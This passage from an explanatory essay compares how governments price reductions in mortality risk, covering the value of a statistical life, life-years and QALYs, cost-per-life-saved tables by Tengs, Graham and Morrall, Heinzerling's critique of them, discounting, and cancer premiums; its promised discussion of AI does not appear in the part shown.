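# Why governments pay very different amounts to reduce equal risks, and what this predicts for AI

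## What it means to price a reduction in risk

Governments lower people's chances of dying by vaccinating children, inspecting factories, limiting air pollution, keeping armies and tracking asteroids. Each measure costs money, so an economist can ask what the government pays per unit of risk reduced. The answers differ enormously. In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a chapter of a World Bank guide to health spending in developing countries, Jamison, Breman and Measham (2006) estimate that coronary bypass surgery costs more than $25,000 for each year of healthy life gained, while new antimalarial drugs cost $8 to $20 in places where older ones had stopped working. The money spent to gain one healthy year through surgery would have bought more than a thousand through the drugs.

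There may be good reasons for a gap like this, because the drugs do nothing for a patient with blocked arteries and a country may want to treat both illnesses. But nobody can judge those reasons without first stating both prices in the same unit. A common unit matters even more when we compare heart surgery with threats that could kill millions, such as war, pandemics and advanced AI.

The simplest unit is the cost per life saved, which is the net cost of a measure divided by the number of deaths it is expected to avert. The net cost is the cost minus any savings, such as avoided hospital bills. Jamison and colleagues calculated that in South Asia, volunteers and trained lay people who respond first to accidents save lives for about $128 per life, while a community ambulance costs about $1,100 per life.

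### The value of a statistical life

A crash barrier slightly lowers the risk for everyone who drives past it, and no one can say afterwards which drivers would otherwise have died. Most safety measures work this way, so analysts add up the small reductions. If a measure cuts the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, on average one fewer of them will die. Analysts call this saving one statistical life.

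To compare that gain with its cost, governments want to know what it is worth to the people who receive it. The standard illustration comes from EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Suppose that each of the 100,000 people would pay, on average, $100 for a cut of 1 in 100,000 in their risk of dying over the next year. Together they would pay $10 million, and the group would lose one member fewer. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is this amount, and one person's answer is enough to calculate it:

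VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

The name misleads people because the VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small changes in risk. Few people who would pay $100 for the small cut could pay $10 million to escape certain death, and many would give everything they had. EPA notes that its rules typically lower a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. The agency has proposed a plainer label, the "value of mortality risk", with prices given per micro-risk, which is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million equals $10 per micro-risk.

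Economists have two main ways of finding out what people would pay to reduce a risk. One is to look at wages. Dangerous jobs have to pay more than safe jobs that are otherwise alike, and *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, describes how studies infer workers' preferences from this difference. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death pays $1,000 a year more, the workers who take it are accepting $10 million per statistical life. The method's accuracy depends on how well researchers can separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of skill, region, unions and other factors. It also assumes that workers know the risks, and people who choose dangerous work may mind danger less than the general public does.

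The other way to price a small reduction in risk is a contingent valuation survey, in which researchers describe the reduction and ask people what they would pay for it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the manual British officials follow when appraising spending or regulation, ranks surveys below evidence from behaviour because answers are often biased or inconsistent.

Estimates from both methods vary widely. EPA (2024) lists the 26 estimates behind its figure, 21 from labour markets and five from surveys, and they run from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. Kniesner and Leeth's three estimates are $1.34 million for the United States, $7.39 million for Australia and $17.02 million for Japan. EPA fits a curve to all 26 and uses its mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. The studies appeared between 1974 and 1991, and EPA concedes that most of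 them may contain considerable measurement error and may reflect attitudes to risk that have since changed.

### Official values

American departments each choose their own VSL. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets one for road, rail and air safety, and the department updates it every year for changes in prices and real incomes. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) reports a central value and low and high alternatives for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

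Britain calls the same quantity the "value of a prevented fatality". HM Treasury gives no figure in its manual and refers officials to the transport ministry's data book. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives the average cost of a road death, in 2023 prices despite the title. *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, from the Health and Safety Executive, gives the cost that the workplace regulator uses for a workplace death.

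| Used for | Value per death averted | Price level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport | $14.2 million | 2025 | U.S. Department of Transportation |
| US health | $14.1 million for 2026 (low $6.6 million, high $21.5 million) | 2025 | Kearsley |
| US environment | $10.7 million | 2022 | EPA |
| British roads | £2.41 million | 2023 | Transport Scotland |
| British workplaces | £2.26 million | 2025 | HSE |

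Inflation since 2022 explains only part of the gap between the EPA's figure and those of the other two American departments. HHS starts from a newer review of the research and raises its value with real earnings as well as prices, whereas the EPA adjusts old estimates for inflation alone. The British values are lower still, less than a third of the HHS figure at any recent exchange rate. They are also made up differently, because the Department for Transport adds lost output and medical costs to the "human cost" that people would pay to avoid. In its 2012 figures, the human cost was about two-thirds of the total. According to TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, the method behind the willingness-to-pay part has not changed since 1997.

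The official value of a statistical life (VSL) depends on which studies a department accepts and how it updates them, and officials can revise those choices. The Department of Transportation started with a value of $2.5 million in January 1993 (Gribbin 2008, *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*), and its value for 2012 was $9.1 million. From 2004 to 2008, the EPA's air office used a lower value than the rest of the agency. In February 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew the VSL guidance it had adopted in 2024, saying that the guidance was out of line with other federal agencies and gave the appearance of inflating benefits to support rules the commission wanted (CPSC 2026).

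An official value also has no effect unless an agency multiplies it by the number of deaths at stake. Milford (2026), a member of Colorado's Air Quality Control Commission, criticises the EPA for leaving health benefits out of its analysis of a rule on power turbines, although the agency has long been able to estimate them. HM Treasury warns British officials that if they leave the value of lower fatality risk out of an appraisal, they in effect treat human safety as worth nothing.

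### Life-years and quality of life

Counting lives gives equal value to preventing the death of an infant and preventing the death of an 85-year-old. Many health economists prefer to count the years of life gained, which favours the young. Analysts usually reduce this advantage by discounting, which means giving a year in the distant future less weight than a year now. At the 3% annual rate that Jamison and colleagues use, the 80 years ahead of a newborn count as about 30.

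HHS calculates a value per life-year by dividing its VSL by a person's remaining years of life, after discounting. An American aged 40, about the average age in the studies behind the VSL, can expect 40.7 more years, or 23.1 after discounting at 3%. Dividing the VSL of $14.1 million by 23.1 gives $611,000 per life-year, as Kearsley sets out. At a discount rate of 7%, the 40.7 years come to 13.7, and the value per life-year rises to $1,030,000.

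Counting life-years instead of lives can change the result of an analysis by a large factor. Suppose a measure gives one person ten more years. Discounted at 3%, those years equal about 8.5 years today, which are worth $5.2 million at the HHS life-year value. Counted as one statistical life saved, the same measure is worth $14.1 million. EPA does not recommend life-year values, because they assume that every year is worth the same amount and that the VSL is the sum of the values of those years. Studies of how willingness to pay changes with age disagree on both points. Some find that it peaks in middle age, some that it rises, and some that it hardly changes.

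Some measures count health as well as time. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a score for health in that year, so two years at a score of 0.5 make one QALY. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which the World Bank guide uses, applies weights for the severity of a disability, and an averted DALY is roughly a healthy year gained. Jamison and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with onchocerciasis, or river blindness. Preventing it averts few deaths, so a count of lives would give the work little value, but a count of DALYs gives it a high value because blindness carries a heavy weight.

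The QALY also has several prices. HHS values one at $726,000, using the 3% rate. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026 (NICE 2026). HHS estimates what people would pay out of their own pockets for better health, while NICE's threshold, which the government sets, limits what a tax-funded service will normally pay for a new medicine. NICE expected the latest increase in the threshold to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year.

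### Disasters that may never happen

Statistical lives can be used to price protection against events that have never happened. Suppose a programme costing $1 billion cuts the chance of a disaster by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, and the disaster would kill 10 million people. The programme would save an expected 1,000 lives, at $1 million each.

Expected deaths averted = 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000

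Cost per life saved = $1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $1 million

At the HHS value of $14.1 million per statistical life, the benefit is $14.1 billion, fourteen times the cost. The calculation looks strange next to the certain benefits of hospital care, since there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that the programme makes no difference to whether the disaster happens. For each citizen, however, the programme resembles a road-safety measure. If everyone in a country of 340 million is equally likely to be among the dead, it lowers each person's risk by about 3 in a million and costs each person about $3. The HHS value implies that people would pay about $41 for that reduction.

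The 0.01 percentage points is the uncertain number. Road engineers can count crashes before and after they install a barrier, but nobody can do this for disasters that happen once in centuries or have never happened, so the reduction in probability has to come from models and expert judgment. Any error in that estimate changes the cost per life by the same factor. If the true reduction is a tenth as large, each life costs $10 million, and if it is a hundredth as large, each life costs $100 million.

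Analysts can avoid some of this difficulty through break-even analysis, by calculating how large the reduction would have to be for the programme to be worth its cost. Here it is $1 billion divided by the value of 10 million statistical lives, or about 7 in a million. An official who cannot say whether a programme cuts the risk by 50 or 200 in a million can still approve it, because both figures are well above 7.

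Counting expected deaths also makes a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10 million people equivalent to losing 1,000 people for certain, and some people think a catastrophe should count for more. Some government departments do not make this calculation. HM Treasury notes that defence's contribution to peace and security is hard to express in money, so British officials typically compare the costs of different ways to reach a given military objective, without asking whether the objective would save enough lives to justify its cost.

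### How to save the most lives with a fixed budget

A government can compare measures without any VSL. If it has a fixed budget and wants to avert as many deaths as possible, it needs only the marginal cost of risk reduction, meaning what the next unit of safety costs in each programme. For example, according to Jamison and colleagues, $1 million spent on a second opportunity for measles immunisation averts between 800 and 66,000 deaths, depending mostly on how common measles is. The same sum spent on adding the Hib vaccine, which protects against a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia, averts between 10 and 800.

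An invented example shows when a government should stop moving money between programmes. The government has $60 million to divide between road safety and chemical plant safety. Each further $10 million spent on either programme prevents fewer deaths than the last, because officials fix the worst junctions and the most dangerous plants first.

| Successive $10 million | Deaths averted on roads | Deaths averted at plants |
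|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 |
| Second | 7 | 3 |
| Third | 5 | 1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 3 | 0 |

If the government gives each programme $30 million, it averts 22 deaths on the roads and 10 at the plants, 32 in all. The last $10 million at the plants averts only one death but would avert four on the roads, so moving it raises the total to 35 at no extra cost. The government now spends $40 million on roads and $20 million on plants. Moving another $10 million would avert three more deaths on the roads but three fewer at the plants, so no further transfer helps. The last $10 million at the plants and the next $10 million on the roads both save lives at about $3.3 million each. If the government could move money in ever smaller amounts, it would save the most lives with the money available by stopping where the marginal cost of saving a life was the same in both programmes.

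The rule has limits in practice. It maximises the number of lives saved without regard to whose they are. In the World Bank guide, vitamin A capsules cost $6 to $12 per DALY averted, against $33 to $35 for adding the vitamin to sugar, but capsules may reach only families who visit a clinic, and a health minister may reasonably pay extra to reach the others. Cost per life saved also leaves out benefits besides health, such as the convenience of piped water.

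The example also separates three quantities that people often confuse: total spending, spending relative to the size of the threat, and marginal cost. The marginal costs of the two programmes are as close to equal as steps of $10 million allow, and the government could not save one more person by moving money between them. Total spending is $40 million on roads and $20 million on plants, which could be misread as a sign that the government cares twice as much about roads. If road accidents would kill 400 people a year without the programmes and accidents at plants 20, spending per expected death is $100,000 on the roads and $1 million at the plants. That could be misread as a sign that the government values chemical workers ten times as highly as drivers.

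Only the marginal cost shows whether money is in the wrong place, and it is the hardest of the three to find. Budgets record total spending, but the marginal cost depends on what additional money would achieve, and so on whether useful work remains to be done. A disease that kills many people may receive little money because researchers have no promising treatment to test. Spending per expected death is still a useful clue. If two threats respond to money in much the same way and the cheapest measures come first, the threat with less spending per expected death probably has cheaper opportunities left. The clue is weak when the threats differ in kind, and anyone who argues from it has to show that useful measures are waiting for funds.

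### Costs that no budget shows

Governments also reduce risk through regulations that make other people pay for safety. If a regulator requires a device that adds $500 to the price of each new car, and people buy 15 million new cars a year, the public pays $7.5 billion a year for the rule. The government itself spends little more than the salaries of the officials who wrote and enforce it. EPA notes that people sometimes pay for environmental policies through taxes, but more commonly through higher prices for goods whose production, use or disposal pollutes.

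American agencies estimate such costs for large rules before they issue them. One statute requires a cost-benefit analysis for most rules that could make state, local and tribal governments, or private firms, spend more than a threshold amount in a single year, which Kearsley puts at $193 million in 2025 dollars. Think tanks add up the agencies' estimates. Partway through 2026, American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) put the net cost of that year's final rules at minus $1.1 trillion, because agencies expected loosening or repealing rules to save far more than new rules would cost.

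Sums this large can reverse a comparison between hazards. Governments control air pollution and workplace accidents mostly through rules, so their budgets understate what the country pays to reduce these hazards. They pay directly for armies and asteroid surveys, so the budgets for those come close to the full cost. The cost per life saved includes both taxes and compliance costs, dollar for dollar, because the public bears both. A study that counted only taxes would make regulated safety look almost free.

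## How much the cost of saving a life varies between everyday hazards

For decades, American researchers have collected estimates of what safety measures cost and put them on a single scale. The best-known collection is *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. Tengs and colleagues searched published economic analyses for technologies and changes in behaviour that lower the chance of early death in a defined group of people. They kept estimates that applied to the United States and gave figures for both cost and effect.

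The search produced 587 entries in three groups: medicine, including vaccinations and advice on quitting smoking; injury reduction, covering cars, aircraft and fires; and control of toxins such as arsenic, asbestos, benzene and radiation. The original analysts had used many different methods, so the team set its own definitions and revised the published figures to fit them where possible. It then divided each measure's net cost by the years of life the measure would save.

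| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2.8 million |
| All 587 entries | $42,000 |

The typical toxin control cost almost 150 times as much per year of life saved as the typical medical measure. Individual measures varied far more, from some that saved more money than they cost to others that cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

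Tengs (1997), in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a think tank, picked out some of the measures by name.

| Measure | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Advising pregnant women to stop smoking | Saves money |
| Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia, with treatment | $236 |
| Breast cancer screening every three years from age 50 to 65 | $2,700 |
| Banning asbestos in brake blocks | $29,000 |
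| Heart transplants | $158,000 |
| Seat belts on school buses | $2.8 million |
| Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants | $5.4 million |
| Banning asbestos in automatic transmission parts | $66 million |

The number of people a measure reaches does not predict its place in the table. Millions of children ride school buses, but fatal bus crashes are so rare that seat belts save very few lives. Few workers handled asbestos brake blocks, but they were in constant danger, so a ban gained many years of life for its cost.

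### Moving the money

Tengs used two of these measures to show how moving money between them could save more years of life. Hospitals already screened about 80% of black newborns for sickle cell anaemia. Screening the rest would cost about $45,000 a year and add a total of 192 years to the children's lives. If the government took that $45,000 from emission controls at phosphorus plants, which cost $5.4 million per life-year, the people the controls protect would lose a combined three days of life or so.

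She then applied the idea to ten measures at once. Americans were spending about $210 million a year on them and gaining 7,645 life-years. Spending the same sum on the most cost-effective measures first would gain 9,325. Other plausible rules would gain less. Starting with the measures that reach the most people would gain 8,999, starting with the cheapest programmes 8,367, and starting with those that save the most life-years 8,357.

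Doctors advised only 80% of pregnant smokers to quit. Advising the rest would gain about 1,310 life-years, which is most of the extra 1,680. Because this advice saves money, the country could gain those years without cutting anything else. This makes a very strong case for giving the advice, but it is weaker evidence that spending on emission controls prevented the gain.

In 1996 Tengs and the Harvard professor John Graham published the same calculation for the 185 measures that had national figures for cost and effect. They asked experts what share of the people who could benefit from each measure already received it. According to Tengs's account for the NCPA, the 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years, an average of about $36,000 each. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures, and nothing on those above roughly $600,000 per life-year,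 would save 1,230,000 life-years.

Gaining the extra 638,000 life-years would mean preventing 60,200 more deaths every year. Alternatively, the country could prevent as many deaths as before and spend $31.1 billion less. This saving exceeds the $21.4 billion it was spending because the cheapest measures save more money than they cost.

Tengs also analyzed government regulations separately. The 139 regulations in the data cost $4.11 billion a year and saved 94,000 life-years, while the best use of the same money would have saved 211,000. So better regulation accounts for less than a fifth of the total gain. People who later quoted the 60,000 figure often left this out.

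### Regulations compared with each other

Graham had found a similar pattern well before the Harvard project. In *Value of a Life*, Graham and Vaupel (1981) drew 57 comparisons between one policy and a stricter or newer one from 35 studies of health, safety and environmental programmes. For each they calculated the extra cost per extra life saved. The median was $50,000 for the consumer product agency's options, $64,000 for the road safety agency's, $102,000 for the health department's, $2.6 million for the EPA's and $12.1 million for those of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces.

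Analysts in 24 of the 35 studies put a money value on each life saved, but they used different methods. Fifteen studies used the earnings that a person loses by dying early, with a median of $217,000. Seven used what people would pay for a lower risk, which is the basis of the modern VSL, with a median of $625,000. The choice of value could have changed the result in only 11 of the 57 comparisons. In 34 others, the cost per life saved was below $170,000, so the stricter policy passed a cost-benefit test on almost any valuation. In the remaining 12, it was above $3 million, so the policy failed on almost any valuation.

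Ranking the policies by cost per life-year instead of cost per life saved hardly changed their order but widened the gaps between them, because road accidents kill younger people. Road accident victims lose 41 years of life on average, compared with 16 for cancer victims.

Part of the spread comes from how strict each rule is. Limiting workers' exposure to acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, to 2 parts per million would have cost $3.5 million per life saved. Lowering the limit from 2 to 1 would have cost $28.8 million per additional life saved, and lowering it from 1 to 0.2 would have cost $169.2 million. The last step would have cost 48 times as much per life as the first, even though the hazard and the agency were the same. An agency that tightens a rule until almost no risk remains will look wasteful beside one that stops early, even if both began with cheap improvements.

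John Morrall, an economist at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), compiled the table that later writers quoted most in arguments about regulation. *A Review of the Record* (Morrall, 1986) covers the 44 federal rules on deadly risks for which agencies had published reasonably complete estimates. Morrall lowered benefit figures that agencies had plainly exaggerated. He subtracted benefits such as avoided property damage from the costs, and he counted 50 avoided hospital stays, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one life saved. He discounted costs and lives at 10% a year.

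| Status of the rule | Number | Median cost per life saved (1984 dollars) | Average cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 26 | $2 million | $23 million |
| Proposed | 10 | $10 million | $9.1 billion |
| Rejected | 8 | $289 million | $400 million |

Two proposed workplace rules raised the average cost of proposed rules to billions of dollars per life saved. One of them, on formaldehyde, would have cost $72 billion per life. Among adopted rules, the cheapest was a 1967 standard for collapsible steering columns, at about $100,000 per life. OSHA's 1978 limit on arsenic cost nearly 1,000 times as much. Morrall left an adopted ban on a hormone in cattle feed out of this comparison because it cost even more per life.

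The cheap rules were also expected to save most of the lives. Four car design standards accounted for 4,030 of the 5,381 lives a year that the 26 adopted rules were expected to save.

Morrall thought the important difference was between accidents and cancer. Among adopted and proposed rules, the median cost per life saved was $500,000 for the 17 safety rules and $37.6 million for the 19 cancer rules. At those costs, $1 billion would save 2,000 lives through safety rules or 27 through cancer rules. Even within OSHA, which issued both kinds, the most expensive safety rule cost less per life saved than the cheapest cancer rule. Morrall attributed much of the gap to the statutes, which require "reasonable" protection from accidents but near-absolute protection from carcinogens.

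The costs above are averages, and Morrall warned that a rule's marginal cost can be very different. OSHA was then considering a rule to prevent grain dust explosions. Most of the lives it would save were at large export terminals, while most of the costs would fall on small country grain stores. The rule's average cost per life saved looked reasonable, but extending it to the small stores would save few lives for the money.

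Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, extended the record to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001 and still found wide differences. Rules against accidents and heart disease had been more cost-effective than rules against cancer. However, OMB's table of ten rules from 1995 to 2000 shows that controlling toxins is not always expensive. The EPA's limits on toxic emissions from oil refineries saved fewer than ten life-years a year, but their other benefits outweighed their costs, so those life-years had no net cost.

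### Rules that never took effect

Graham called the pattern of American life-saving investments "statistical murder" in testimony to Congress. In 2001 President Bush nominated him to run the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, opposed the nomination and later published an article based on her testimony. The result, *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002), attacked both the data and Graham's use of them.

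She began with the most expensive of the 587 entries, a control on chloroform from paper mills that would cost $99 billion per life-year saved. Graham had described it as an EPA standard that imposed this cost, but the EPA had never proposed it. Nine of the ten most expensive entries were toxin controls, and no agency had adopted any of the nine.

The same was true of most of the environmental measures used to calculate the figure of 60,200 deaths. The EPA had put 11 of the 90 into effect. Thirty-one of the 90 were bans on asbestos products. The EPA never banned ten of those products, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down its bans on the other 21.

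Heinzerling accepts that researchers may study measures nobody has adopted, since these may be the best opportunities. She objects to counting their costs as money the country could move elsewhere. Tengs had said that her team assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. Since 79 environmental measures never took effect, the team must have treated at least 59 of them as partly or fully in place. In the 1997 report, six years after the court's decision, Tengs called the ban on asbestos in brake blocks current practice.

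Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, replied to each of the criticisms. She had explained earlier that experts her team consulted thought companies might have adopted some of the controls without being required to. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, found this implausible. A company has little reason to spend millions of dollars per life saved on pollution controls that mostly benefit other people. Heinzerling had also asked for the implementation rates behind the calculation, but neither Tengs nor Graham supplied them. Heinzerling's argument is much stronger on this point.

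Spending on rules that never existed, however, can make up at most about a fifth of the $21.4 billion that the calculation reallocates, because all 139 regulations in the data together cost $4.11 billion. Even if all of that spending was imaginary, the best plan funds the cheapest measures first, so cutting its budget by a fifth would lose at most a fifth of its life-years. It would still save about 990,000 life-years, against 592,000 or fewer in the existing pattern, so well over half of the claimed gain would remain.

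The mistake does more to undermine Tengs's claim that agencies adopted rules without regard to cost-effectiveness. If her team counted dozens of very expensive rules as partly adopted when agencies had rejected them, she would find no relationship between cost-effectiveness and adoption even if one existed. Morrall recorded each rule's legal status, and the median cost per life saved was more than 100 times as high for rejected rules as for adopted ones. Agencies rejected many of the least cost-effective rules, although they also adopted some expensive ones.

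Heinzerling also objects that the 60,000 figure was used to blame regulators. More than half of the potential gain was in medicine, and only about 5% was in toxin control. Moving money among the EPA's own programmes would have produced less than 2%. By the researchers' data, doctors who fail to give cheap advice are far more to blame than the EPA. Graham nevertheless cited the research in support of bills to restrain regulators, and economists cited the figure before a Senate committee as if it described regulation. Tengs rejected this reading, telling the Senate that neither paper analysed the regulatory system's output.

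### Cancers that appear decades later

The dispute over discounting matters more for the gap between accidents and cancer. A seat belt can save its wearer on the day of a crash, but a limit on a carcinogen today prevents cancers that would appear many years from now. Tengs and Graham discounted future life-years at 5% a year. At that rate, if a measure saves a 35-year-old who then lives to 77, the last of those 42 years counts as about an eighth of a year. Heinzerling argues that a person who dies of cancer in 30 years loses a whole life, and that nothing justifies counting that death as less than a quarter of one.

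Tengs defended discounting future lives with an argument that economists call the Keeler–Cretin paradox. Suppose it costs $1 million to save a life now or at any later date, and lives count equally whenever they are saved. Money invested at 5% doubles in about 14 years, so waiting would save two lives instead of one. The same reasoning would apply 14 years later, so the government would keep waiting and never save anyone. Morrall similarly points out that an analyst who discounts costs but not lives would prefer a rule that saves 100 people in ten years to an equally costly rule that saves 99 people now.

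Heinzerling calls the paradox fantastical. The cost of saving a life may rise as fast as invested money grows, and a government that lets a carcinogen into the air this year cannot undo the exposure later. These are good reasons to doubt that waiting is an option, but they don't show that delay should carry no weight. Many people would rather avoid a fatal crash this year than a fatal cancer in 2055, if only because they would live longer. Cost per life-year already reflects part of this difference, since the cancer victim would lose fewer years of life.

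The choice of discount rate therefore matters more than the principle of discounting. Morrall used 10%, while HHS uses 3% and 7% today. If a rule prevents cancers that would have killed people 20 years after the spending, a 10% rate counts each of those deaths as about a seventh of a death now, which makes the cost per life saved almost seven times as high as it would be without discounting. Removing the discount would then reduce Morrall's median for cancer rules from $37.6 million to about $5.6 million, still 11 times his median for safety rules. With a 30-year delay, the cancer median would fall to about $2.2 million, roughly four times the safety median.

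| Delay before the deaths | Cancer median, with the 10% discount removed | Multiple of the safety median |
|---|---|---|
| None | $37.6 million | 75 |
| 20 years | $5.6 million | 11 |
| 30 years | $2.2 million | 4 |

These are only illustrations, since each rule has its own delay, and removing the discount entirely is the most favourable treatment cancer rules could receive. But they suggest that Morrall's method produced a large part of the 75-fold gap. Other features of his method narrowed the gap. He believed that agencies exaggerated cancer risks by more than he could correct for, and he counted lives rather than years of life, which favours cancer rules because their beneficiaries are older.

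### Benefits that the tables leave out

The tables count only deaths, but toxic chemicals can also damage the lungs, nerves, blood and reproductive system, and they harm wildlife. Heinzerling adds that cancer is often the only fatal effect analysts can estimate, so a rule may prevent deaths that the calculation omits. Most of the studies behind the cancer estimates followed white male workers, who may be healthier than the children, elderly people and others who breathe the same pollution.

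Tengs replied that non-environmental measures have uncounted benefits too. Seat belts prevent injuries as well as deaths, and medical treatment improves patients' quality of life. Heinzerling answered that almost every environmental rule protects nature as well as people, unlike a motorcycle helmet law.

The median toxin control costs $2.8 million per life-year saved, and the median injury measure costs $48,000. For the toxin control to match the injury measure, its uncounted benefits would have to be worth about $2.75 million more per life-year saved. This is hard to believe of a control whose main purpose is to prevent cancer, but quite possible where, as Heinzerling says often happens, the main purpose is something else. A rule that saves a whole river and happens to prevent one cancer will have a very high cost per life-year, but that cost is almost no guide to whether the rule is worth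 having.

The selection of measures was also narrow. Of the 90 environmental measures behind the 60,200 figure, 81 came from two legal provisions that were already obsolete or out of use, so they are poor evidence about environmental regulation in general. Heinzerling pointed out that the tables omit military spending, although governments justify much of it as protecting lives. She suggested that anyone who wants to move money to where it saves the most lives should ask whether the money for the B-2 bomber could save more elsewhere.

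### Errors in the cost estimates

Nearly all of the figures for regulations are forecasts made before the rule took effect. Heinzerling argues that forecasts overstate the cost of environmental rules, because the rules push companies to find cheaper ways of cutting pollution. Morrall agreed that companies often find cheaper ways to comply, and partly for that reason he accepted the agencies' cost figures mostly unchanged. Ackerman, an economist at Tufts University, reviewed the research on this question and addressed OMB analysts' contrary claim that agencies more often underestimate costs or overestimate benefits. If errors run in both directions, they make individual entries unreliable but don't show whether the table's figures are too high or too low overall.

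Some measures appear more than once in the collections, and their differing estimates give an idea of how unreliable the entries are. One analyst estimated that banning urea-formaldehyde foam insulation in homes would cost $11,000 per life-year, and another estimated $220,000. Two estimates for controlling arsenic at glass plants were $2.3 million and $51 million. Graham and Vaupel's figures for compulsory air bags ranged from no net cost to $408,000 per life saved.

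Two analysts' estimates for the same measure can differ about 20-fold, so a gap that size between two measures with one estimate each may not reflect a real difference. The medians of large groups are more reliable because errors in individual estimates partly cancel out, unless they all go in the same direction. A gap of several hundred times is unlikely to come from estimation error alone.

### How much of the spread is real

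The largest figures in the tables, $99 billion per life-year and $72 billion per life, should be excluded because they come from rules that had not been adopted. They are better evidence for the agencies' judgment than against it. Among adopted rules, Morrall found a nearly 1,000-fold difference in cost per life between steering columns and arsenic. That would shrink to roughly 150-fold if the arsenic deaths were 20 years in the future and were counted in full despite the delay. Ten of his 26 adopted rules cost $19 million or more per life, and $19 million is about twice the highest of the 16 estimates he found of what people will pay for safety, which ran from $400,000 to $9.7 million. A similar correction for delay would bring the cheapest of the ten within that range, so fewer rules are plainly excessive than he thought, though probably not zero. Morrall wrote in 2003 that most of the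 specific criticism of his first table rested on misrepresentations and mistakes.

The best evidence that the differences are real comes from comparing sickle cell screening with heart transplants, which avoids the disputed rules. Both were standard American medical practice, and both help identifiable patients within a few years, but transplants cost about 670 times as much per year of life saved. Neither figure depends on unadopted regulations or on cancers decades away, and the benefits both figures omit are improvements in health. Hospitals performed transplants while one in five black newborns was not screened for sickle cell disease, though screening cost a few hundred dollars per year of life saved.

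The American regulations in these tables all date from 2001 or earlier, but wide differences also appear in later years and in other countries. In 2006, the World Bank's comparison of heart surgery with malaria drugs showed a similar gap in developing countries. More recently, GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, has estimated that handing out malaria nets averts the death of a child under five for about $7,000. At its official VSL, the US health department would approve a domestic rule that cost 2,000 times as much per death averted.

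## When different prices for the same risk are justified

Critics often treat gaps like the one between sickle cell screening and heart transplants as proof that governments are irrational. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Equal risks deserve equal spending.
2. The two hazards pose equal risks.
3. The government spends much more on one hazard than on the other.
4. So the government's spending is irrational.

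The measured gaps support the premise about what governments spend. The two premises about equality run into hard cases.

Equal risks do not always justify equal spending, since extra money for a disease that nobody knows how to prevent or treat may save no one. Critics of unequal spending can still argue that the marginal cost of reducing each risk should be equal.

That version still assumes that preventing a death is worth the same in every case. Two risks can be equal in expected deaths but differ in many other ways. A 1-in-100,000 chance of dying threatens many more years of life for a child than for an 85-year-old. A climber takes such a risk for pleasure, while a woman living beside a chemical plant has no say in it. The death may come in a car crash this year or from cancer in 2055. Ten expected deaths may mean ten separate accidents or a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a thousand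 people.

A price gap between two seemingly equal risks is justified only if some difference between them matters enough to account for the size of the gap. If preventing a death from one hazard is worth three times as much as preventing a death from another, the government should keep spending on the first hazard until its marginal cost per life saved is three times as high. A hundredfold gap requires a difference that makes one death a hundred times as bad as another.

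### Dread and cancer

In 2001, HSE, the British workplace regulator, valued preventing an accidental death at about £1 million and preventing a cancer death at twice that, to account for dread (McDonald, Chilton and colleagues, 2016, *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions*). Cancer usually kills after a long illness, and patients know what is coming. The doubling also matched a 1982 survey in which Britons were willing to pay almost twice as much to reduce cancer deaths as to reduce the same number of road deaths.

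Later surveys have found very different cancer premiums. Respondents to a national US survey in *Cancer premiums and latency effects* (Van Houtven, Sullivan and Dockins, 2008) valued avoiding a fatal cancer that would appear in five years about three times as highly as avoiding an immediate fatal car accident. The premium fell to 50% for a cancer 25 years away. *Assessing whether there is a cancer premium* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2014) used another large US survey and found a 21% premium for cancer after a ten-year delay. *All cancers are not created equal* (Alberini et al.) lists three studies that find a substantial premium and three that find no significant difference.

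The surveys may disagree because they mix two opposing effects. People dislike the illness that comes before a cancer death, but they also care less about a death that is further away. McDonald and colleagues write this as a formula:

Value of preventing a cancer death ÷ value of preventing a road death = (1 + x) ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Here x is the premium for the illness and dread, r is the yearly rate at which people discount future risks, and n is how many years later the cancer death comes.

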